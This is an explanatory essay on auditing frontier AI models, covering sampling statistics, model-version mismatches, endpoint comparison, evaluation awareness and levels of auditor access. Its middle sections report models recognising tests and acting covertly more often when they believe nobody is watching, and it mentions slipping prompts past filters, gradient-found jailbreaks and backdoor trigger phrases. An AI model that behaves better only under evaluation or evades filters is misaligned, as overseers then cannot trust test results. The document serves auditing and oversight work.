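### A safeguard that is off one day in ten

Suppose a developer has promised that a filter checks every request for help with weapons, but the filter is off on 10% of days. If an auditor announces a one-day visit, the developer makes sure the filter is on, and she finds nothing. If she announces a thirty-day visit, she also finds nothing, although the developer has at least had to run the filter for thirty days.

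Now suppose she picks her days at random and tells nobody. Each day has a 90% chance of being good. The chance that *k* independent days are all good is 0.9^*k*, so her chance of finding at least one lapse is 1 − 0.9^*k*. The table gives the results, along with two less favourable cases.

| Random days checked | Filter off 10% of days | Off 10% of days, but her test notices only half the lapses | Filter off 1% of days |
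|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% |

An auditor needs 29 days of checks to have a 95% chance of catching a filter that is off one day in ten, and 299 days if it is off one day in a hundred. Thirty clean days are therefore decent evidence against frequent lapses but poor evidence against rare ones, since she would miss the filter that is off one day in a hundred about 74% of the time. A rare lapse may still be serious, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs the filter to be off only once.

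The formula assumes that she draws her days independently from the whole year, so ten days in a row are not a substitute. Suppose the filter is off for a single stretch of 36 days, perhaps because an engineer disabled it during an upgrade and forgot to turn it back on. A ten-day visit at a random time of year would overlap with that stretch about 12% of the time, while ten separate random days would catch it about 65% of the time.

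An auditor also has to test the filter before anyone can switch it back on. If she signs in at reception at nine and gets a login at eleven, the company has had two hours' notice. If the filter is off one day in ten, and staff manage to restore it in time on nine out of ten of those days, her chance of catching a lapse falls from 10% to 1% per visit. Thirty visits would then have only a 26% chance of finding at least one.

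The rate of lapses may also change once the company knows that random checks have begun. If engineers leave the filter on more often because they fear a visit, the auditor will find fewer lapses and users will be safer.

Even an unannounced audit may not show normal behaviour, because people may act differently once the auditor arrives. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends its surveyors without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of those admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per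 800 admissions.

That effect is small, and its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, so it could be close to zero. But when the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the real dates showed a larger fall in deaths than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

It isn't clear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in the number of admissions, the length of stay or several specific measures of safety, including one common hospital infection. They suggested that doctors and nurses were more vigilant while someone was watching, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School.

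This result carries over better to the people around a model than to tests of the model itself, because a language model doesn't work harder when an inspector is present. An auditor who sits with the team that reviews flagged conversations will probably see them read more carefully than usual, so she should compare what she sees with a sample of their earlier decisions.

### What notice is good for

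Some parts of an audit are hard to do without advance notice. Engineers need time to prepare a helpful-only model, and a long test of an AI agent requires accounts, tools and computing power. The only person who can explain an odd result may also be away. Staff who have had time to look things up may volunteer information the auditor would not have thought to ask for, while people who feel ambushed are more likely to answer only the exact question.

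Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) studied nursing home visits in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*. Unannounced inspections gave a better idea of the care residents actually received, though they did not reveal more risks or different ones. Announced inspections were the best way to assess the organisation and whether it had the conditions for good care. Likewise, an AI auditor might learn more about who can stop a release from an arranged interview, and more about which filters are running from a surprise check.

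The most careful comparison, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), found no clear benefit from surprise. In a randomised trial at 23 Danish public hospitals, the researchers gave every hospital the date of a meeting with its managers and let it assume that surveyors would come in the two days before. At 12 of the hospitals, the surveyors came about three months early. Surveyors judged 96.0% of items fully in order on the surprise visits and 96.5% on the announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance.

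However, hospitals in the trial had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge this. The margin of error is also wide enough that surprise visits could find up to 2.5 percentage points more failings, which would be a lot next to the 3.5% that surveyors found with notice. The trial is decent evidence that notice does little harm when nothing depends on the result, but much depends on it for a developer a few weeks from a launch, with investors and customers waiting for the system card.

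In an earlier Australian pilot, by contrast, more organisations would have missed the pass mark on short-notice visits than at their previous survey, according to Ehlers and colleagues. The pilot, reported in Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues' *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, covered 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices. All the participants had volunteered, and the numbers are small.

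Australia has required short-notice assessment of its hospitals since July 2023. In *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals given a longer warning may put their most compliant staff on duty, draw up a timetable that avoids weak spots, or distract or befriend the assessors. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that short notice works better, and are now collecting evidence at two hospitals in Queensland.

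Regulators can use both notice and surprise. European Union law makes unannounced food inspections the default but allows notice where an inspector couldn't do the job without it. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, the Dutch health inspectorate tells hospitals and clinics which themes it will look at in the coming months, such as hygiene in operating theatres, and then generally arrives unannounced. This gives them a reason to review the hygiene rules without telling them which day to prepare for.

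## Whether the model tested is the model in use

Even an excellent, unannounced test can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model people are using. The company may have given her a different version, perhaps only because its engineers have since updated the one in use. Or she may have the right version, but it recognises her test and behaves differently than it does with customers. She can check for a different version by giving the same prompts to the model she tested and the one customers use, then comparing the answers. This comparison won't help if the model recognises tests, because a single version then behaves in two ways.

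### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

A well-known mismatch occurred on LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a question there, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. A version that Meta had submitted to LMArena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that this was the public model, then noticed that the public model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the match-ups, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental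 model's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by including "experimental" in the model's name, but no one could tell from that word what was different. LMArena updated its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models.

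*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found a wider problem in data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. A few large companies could test many private variants on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of ten variants adds about 100 points to a model's score. On the usual scale for such ratings, that is enough to win about 64% of votes against a previously equal opponent. Some of the gain may be real, because one variant may be better than the others, but chance also affects each score and tends to have raised the highest one.

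The same companies collected more of the questions users asked. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% in a controlled experiment, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought one of those models was getting too few votes. They acknowledge this in the paper. Their main proposals are to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on how many variants a company may test at once. Both would be fair to any company. A safety auditor who receives one checkpoint can similarly ask how many others the company tested and how they did.

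### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The model can also change while an evaluator is writing up the results. In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reported that the model was the first to complete the whole simulated attack "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower"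 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two checkpoints had been equally skilled, luck alone would have split the nine successes on "The Last Ones" at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Better evidence that the model had improved comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill and found that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was about seven months ahead of the trend.

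Anthropic gave the later version to its partners on 7 April, so AISI's first result was for an earlier version than the one those partners were using. Epoch AI thinks this explains part of the public argument over whether Mythos was exceptional. Some people who found it no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early version, and they may have been right about that version.

The tested version can also be the stronger one. Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a description of that version as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". A result for an early checkpoint therefore doesn't set a reliable minimum or maximum for the released model. But the early version may have been more useful for testing what Anthropic's own staff could do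 with its models.

AISI suggests retesting a model after significant updates and after configuration drift, for instance when the company adds a tool such as web search or lets the model read longer documents. An auditor can follow this advice only if she finds out that the model or its configuration has changed.

### Comparing samples from two endpoints

An endpoint is an address where a program sends prompts and receives a model's answers. An auditor who has tested a model at an endpoint the company set up for her may want to know whether customers get the same model at theirs. She needs to compare many answers from both endpoints, because language models generate text partly at random and the same model will often give different answers to the same question.

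The simplest method is to count something. Say the audited endpoint answers a certain borderline request 60% of the time and refuses it otherwise, and she wants to notice if the customers' endpoint answers it 70% of the time. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. From each endpoint she then needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350 answers.

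The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so the number of answers needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. She needs about 1,370 answers from each endpoint to tell 70% from 65%, and about 33,000 to tell 70% from 69%. If she collects only 100 from each, she will miss the original ten-point gap about two times in three.

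Counting refusals throws away nearly everything the model wrote. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the full text instead:

1. Send both endpoints the same prompts, for example the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, and collect ten continuations of each.
2. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
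3. Calculate the average agreement within the first endpoint's answers, within the second's, and between the two. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two piles, and repeat the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than nearly all the random ones, the endpoints are probably different.

An example with one-word answers shows why step 3 works. If one endpoint returns "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, two of its answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a second endpoint that returns "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, the probability is 0.52. An answer from the first matches an answer from the second with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The result is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02, whereas identical endpoints would give zero. A gap of 0.02 is hard to detect in a small sample,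 but a 50-token continuation has 50 positions where a difference can appear.

With 250 continuations from each endpoint, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) or a hidden watermark in the text. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantisation. It also detected additional training on as few as 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

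In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then examined 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights and found that 11 were different. At the time, only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

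*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying AI services, describes another test of this kind, by Zhu and colleagues. The auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from her own copy of the model, then ranks them by the probability her copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the service's answer should rank high as often as low over many prompts. She can't use this test on a closed model, because she has no copy to run. Gao and colleagues' method needs only answers, so she could save a few hundred on the day of the audit and compare them with what customers receive a month later.

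### What a match or mismatch tells her

A difference between endpoints is not necessarily harmful. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their measure of difference and scores on a coding test. In some cases the measure was high but the scores were almost the same, often because both models failed the test in different ways. A new system prompt or a filter can also change the answers without changing the weights. A developer that improves its product every week would probably fail a sensitive test every week, so an auditor would do better to treat a failure as a reason to ask what changed and perhaps to repeat the relevant safety tests.

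When the outputs of two endpoints match, the auditor learns only that they match on the prompts she sent. The endpoints might give matching continuations of Wikipedia passages but respond very differently to questions about weapons. If her audit is about weapons, the comparison should include some prompts about weapons.

A match also means little if the provider recognises the auditor's account and routes her prompts to the version she audited. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators and developers each need privacy from the other, for instance so that evaluators can keep their test questions secret. Privacy from the developer would also help with identity checks. Because the checks cost little, an auditor could ask several ordinary customers to send the prompts from their own accounts. This doesn't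 work for a model that only the company's employees can use.

### Why models recognise tests

Even if the tested endpoint exactly matches the one in use, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It can read everything in the auditor's test and may work out that nobody really needs the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use, which is separate from whether the model then acts differently.

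Models may recognize a test because its setting is artificial, and evaluators build artificial settings because they usually want to see something rare. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI agent would break a rule under pressure can't wait months for the right situation at a real company, so she invents a company with staff, emails and a convenient opportunity to break the rule. OpenAI discussed the problem in a post covered by Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain reaction, so a setting that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This can happen even when the evaluator starts from real conversations, because she still has to simulate the tools.

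More realism doesn't always help, because models also believe things that are false. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's experience, Hobbhahn (2025) mentions models that are confused about the current date. In one test, Apollo wanted to tell a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series about its successor. The model would not believe that an "o4" or "o5" existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo changed the whole setup until the model found it plausible.

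### How often they recognise them

Evaluators can measure how well a model recognizes tests by asking it about conversations. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, showed 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered questions about each one, such as whether the person asking seemed to know already what a good response would look like. They then calculated how often each model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than its predecessors.

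The scores depend on details of the method. Every model judged conversations with Claude models to be more like real use, so the mixture of conversations could change which model ranked first. Li and colleagues consider their scores an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested whether they do.

Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises one, because it can do so without writing it down. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from one experimental training run. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn thinks this came from training the model to be more capable, since the run was not meant to change its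 values. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, at least doubled the rate in OpenAI's o3. The rate still rose when the researchers removed every example that mentioned evaluation from the early part of that training. Hobbhahn concludes that evaluation awareness is probably the default for anyone who trains models in this way, rather than one company's mistake.

Rates from different tests can't be compared directly. Hobbhahn recalls spontaneous remarks about testing in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo report on tests for scheming (a model secretly working towards its own goals), where up to a third of the same model's runs included reasoning about being evaluated.

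The rates of evaluation awareness in developers' reports have mostly risen. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported an increase from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, it described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and introduced more detailed measurements based on the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, those measurements linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI uses different measures but also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

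### Whether it changes what they do

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. When Apollo and OpenAI removed mentions of an evaluation from a model's reasoning, the model acted covertly more often, and when they inserted such mentions into other reasoning, it did so less often. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn doesn't know why it was partial, but suggests that the model may weigh several things at once, or that some awareness may remain after the visible words are deleted.

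Anthropic did something similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn says one would expect this if some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests, but that questions about cause and effect remain. He also worries about audits more generally, because if a model mentions the test in 20% of cases, the evaluator has to wonder how many of the other 80% it recognised silently, and how far she can trust those results.

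At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Declining was probably more useful to readers than giving a good score with a warning, since people tend to repeat the score and leave out the warning.

Anthropic has since measured smaller effects. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some bad behaviour, especially compliance with harmful instructions, and changed little else. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it spots suspicious requests, in which case it would also ask this about a real criminal's request and refuse.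 For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported "only modest behavioral effects". cheema complains that the report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect, which makes the 43% hard to interpret. It could mean that 43% of the results are too flattering, or that the model noticed the tests and made choices that reflected badly on it.

A model can look worse when it recognizes that it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

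The difference seems to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that correcting for evaluation awareness would always make a model look more dangerous.

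### What helps an auditor interpret the result

An auditor who can read the chain of thought may learn what the model believed the test was measuring, which is how Hsu and Arnesen separated the good guesses from the bad ones. She can't conclude anything if the model doesn't mention a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so, so a remark about being tested doesn't necessarily invalidate the result.

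Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box methods, which can reveal that a model recognizes a test even when it never says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but an auditor would still have to find out whether it affects how they behave. The paper also notes that developers use different measures to report evaluation awareness, so an auditor may have to repeat the measurement herself before comparing two companies.

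The auditor can check more directly by using records of real use to see whether the model behaves with customers as it did in her test. Only the company has these records, so she would want to draw conversations at random from the full log. She would let the company remove users' personal details before she reads them.

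## Levels of access and levels of assurance

An auditor needs the company's cooperation to sample conversations at random from the full log, or to examine a helpful-only model, a chain of thought or a folder of failed test runs. In January 2026, two groups of researchers published scales for describing how much access a company gives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, for what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

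The names "levels of access" and "levels of assurance" are easy to confuse, but a company can score high on access and low on assurance. For example, an evaluator may be free to examine one model's internals in detail and know nothing about another model the company runs.

### What an evaluator can do with a model

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells her about it, and how long she has. They describe the first as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already applied these terms to AI audits, when outside evaluators of the leading closed models got little more than black-box access.

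With **black-box access**, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. Charnock and colleagues also include access to early checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the chain of thought, and a switch that turns the filters off. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station. An ordinary customer would see only the refusal, but the evaluator can turn off the filters to find out whether the refusal came from a filter or the model itself, and ask the helpful-only version to find out whether the model knew the answer.

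But she learns only about the prompts she thought of and the answers common enough to turn up. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and she asks 100 times, the chance that she never sees it is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

**Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internals. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and a grey-box interface can return the logarithms of these probabilities. With one query, the evaluator can supply the rare answer herself and work out how likely the model was to write it, instead of waiting for it to appear. If the answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, the same one in 1,000. This figure covers only that exact wording, though, and there may be many other ways to say the same thing.

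Grey-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further on her own examples. Refusal training can hide an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning therefore gives her a better estimate of the most the model can do, and of what someone who stole it could make it do.

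She may also see the filters' responses. If a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.80 and a dangerous prompt scores 0.81, a slight change of wording will probably get it through. A black-box tester would see only that the filter had blocked the prompt.

**White-box access** lets her see and change everything. That includes the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it works through a prompt, and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if she changed an input or a weight slightly. When she is looking for a prompt that breaks a safeguard, gradients show her which changes make the forbidden answer more likely, so she doesn't have to rely largely on trial and error. The prompts she finds this way often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

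She can even alter the activations directly, without changing the prompt. This tests whether the model would misbehave in a certain internal state, even if she hasn't yet found a prompt that produces that state.

White-box methods can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from prompts. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator might compare a hundred answers to conservatives with a hundred to liberals and find no difference, but the next pair could still differ. If she has access to the model's activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using the information it would need to flatter either side. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded, and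 Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator picked, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

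*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it works on any kind of AI system and yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if a model recognises tests or the company serves customers a different version. Still, black-box access lets an auditor observe the system's behaviour, which she could not do with only documents and source code.

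How much access an auditor needs depends on her question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, collected public comments on this. According to its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. One commenter wanted auditors studying the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model to be able to simulate what someone could do with a stolen copy. Black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, reveal very little about that when the product is well guarded.

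The colours are only rough labels. Brundage and colleagues' glossary lists the chain of thought under grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. If a report describes access as "grey-box" without listing the tools, readers therefore can't tell what the auditors were able to use. Casper and colleagues want published audits to state exactly what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

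### Information and time

An evaluator also needs information about a model that she can't get from the model itself. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four groups: training data, the deployed configuration, the company's own tests, and its safeguards. For each group, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure.

At the minimal level of access to a company's own tests, the company asserts what it found, perhaps by answering yes or no when asked whether its results conflict with the evaluator's. At the substantial level, it describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the comprehensive level, it provides full reports and transcripts. If a model scored 12% on a hacking test, the transcripts might show whether it lacked the skill or a broken tool stopped most attempts in the first minute. The evaluator couldn't distinguish these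 explanations from the score alone, and probably couldn't from the yes-or-no answer either.

Information also helps the auditor decide where to look. If she knows that the company tried to remove virology papers from the training data, she can test whether the removal worked. Having the company's fine-tuning code may save her weeks, because good settings can take weeks or months to find.

The third dimension is time. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can write tests for the particular model, fix the ones that fail and run them again. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A drawback of a long window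 is that in four weeks the developer may change the model so much that the evaluator's report describes a version nobody will use.

One dimension can make up for a little of another. Log-probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer samples, which saves time, and a good description of the company's tests spares the evaluator from repeating them. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are not substitutes. For example, if somebody has put a backdoor in a model by training it to behave well until a secret phrase appears, an evaluator with black-box access could study the whole training set for months and still miss the phrase among billions of others. White-box methods would give her a better chance of finding it.

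Extensive access doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance. An auditor with full access to the weights can't learn from them which tools employees have connected to the model or how strictly the company has set its filters. If she has every kind of access for only five days, she will probably spend most of that time getting her software to run.

### AL1 to AL3

The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, though it mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match one of their access levels to each of these three. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

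| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Proposed match in the EU Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and filters on or off | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; assertions about the company's tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates, low-risk models |
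| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Tool connections and settings; detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Breakdown of training data; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

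The match is the authors' reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They based the levels on what companies had publicly reported, so a practice that counted as state of the art in January 2026 may become ordinary.

AL1 is described as "minimal information", but it includes the design of the filters and figures on their performance, which count as substantial disclosure in the same paper's taxonomy. The paper puts these in AL1 because, under the Code, outside evaluators are expected to assess whether safeguards work.

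They considered AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers. AL3 was more speculative, since they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. A company can choose different levels for the model and for information, so readers who see "AL2" on a report should check whether it applies to one or both.

### Why developers hold back

Theft of the weights is the most serious worry, because the developer can never take them back. A helpful-only model is dangerous if malicious people can use it, even if the weights stay with the developer. An evaluator who has learned how to get past a filter could leak the method.

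Trade secrets can also leak indirectly. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, such as its size. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few weights is unlikely to do much harm, but sharing certain quantities computed from the weights might let somebody reconstruct the rest. For example, suppose a tiny part of a model multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results. If the inputs 2 and 1 give 7, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 4, the weights must be 3 and 1. Real models are much larger, but someone who sees enough of an internal layer's inputs and outputs can use the same kind of algebra.

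An evaluator who works with several developers may also pass know-how from one to another without meaning to. Even when a company is willing to share information, privacy law can restrict what it shares, and export controls can restrict what foreign nationals see.

Engineers also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, usually in the weeks when they are busiest. A longer evaluation can delay a release.

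Charnock and colleagues list among the risks that a company's reputation may suffer if worrying behaviour becomes public. Most readers of an audit would regard exposing such behaviour as its purpose. The other concerns are real, but this one is a good reason not to leave the decision about access entirely to the developer.

### Controlled interfaces and clean teams

Most of the proposed arrangements let the evaluator work on the model without receiving its weights. In structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends instructions through an interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the interface lets the evaluator run any white-box analysis but not copy the weights. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem, and suggest a procedure in which the developer can object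 to a particular request and someone rules on the objection.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has a more flexible version. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how it works:

1. The company loads the real data or model onto a server, together with a fake version that has the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the fake version and writes her analysis on it.
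3. She submits her code, and the company reads it.
4. If the company approves, the server runs the code on the real material and she receives only the result.

The software is called PySyft. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, describes an evaluation in which an outsider used PySyft to search a developer's private training data for harmful content, starting with mock data. This is much better than asking the company to search and report back. But the company can still reject questions it doesn't like, and it decides what to load in step 1.

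An evaluator can also go to the company and work on its machines. In a similar arrangement, American government statisticians let outside researchers enter a secure building without electronic devices, write their analysis, and leave without the results, which an employee checks and then sends to them. Casper and colleagues also mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and argue that auditors need not be a greater risk than employees. Auditors might even be a smaller risk, they argue, since rival developers are always trying to recruit the employees.

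For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest a "clean team", an idea from company mergers. Before a merger, each side may need to know the other's prices or customers, but the two will still be competitors if the deal falls through. So only a few people see this information, and they stay out of decisions where it would give their own side an advantage. In an AI audit, one specialist could examine the pathogen research and another the security of the weights, so that no single person could leak both.

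Some of these protections get in the way of an audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend "least privilege", an ordinary security rule under which people see only what their task requires. This suits an evaluator with a fixed list of tests much better than an auditor who finds something odd and wants to follow it into a system outside her original task.

To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and that everyone use standard terms to avoid weeks of negotiation. Measures like these don't solve the problem of release dates. Twenty business days is four weeks, so a company has to start earlier or launch later. Charnock and colleagues consider the other difficulties manageable, mainly because of the experience of other industries, which is encouraging but hasn't been tested much in AI.

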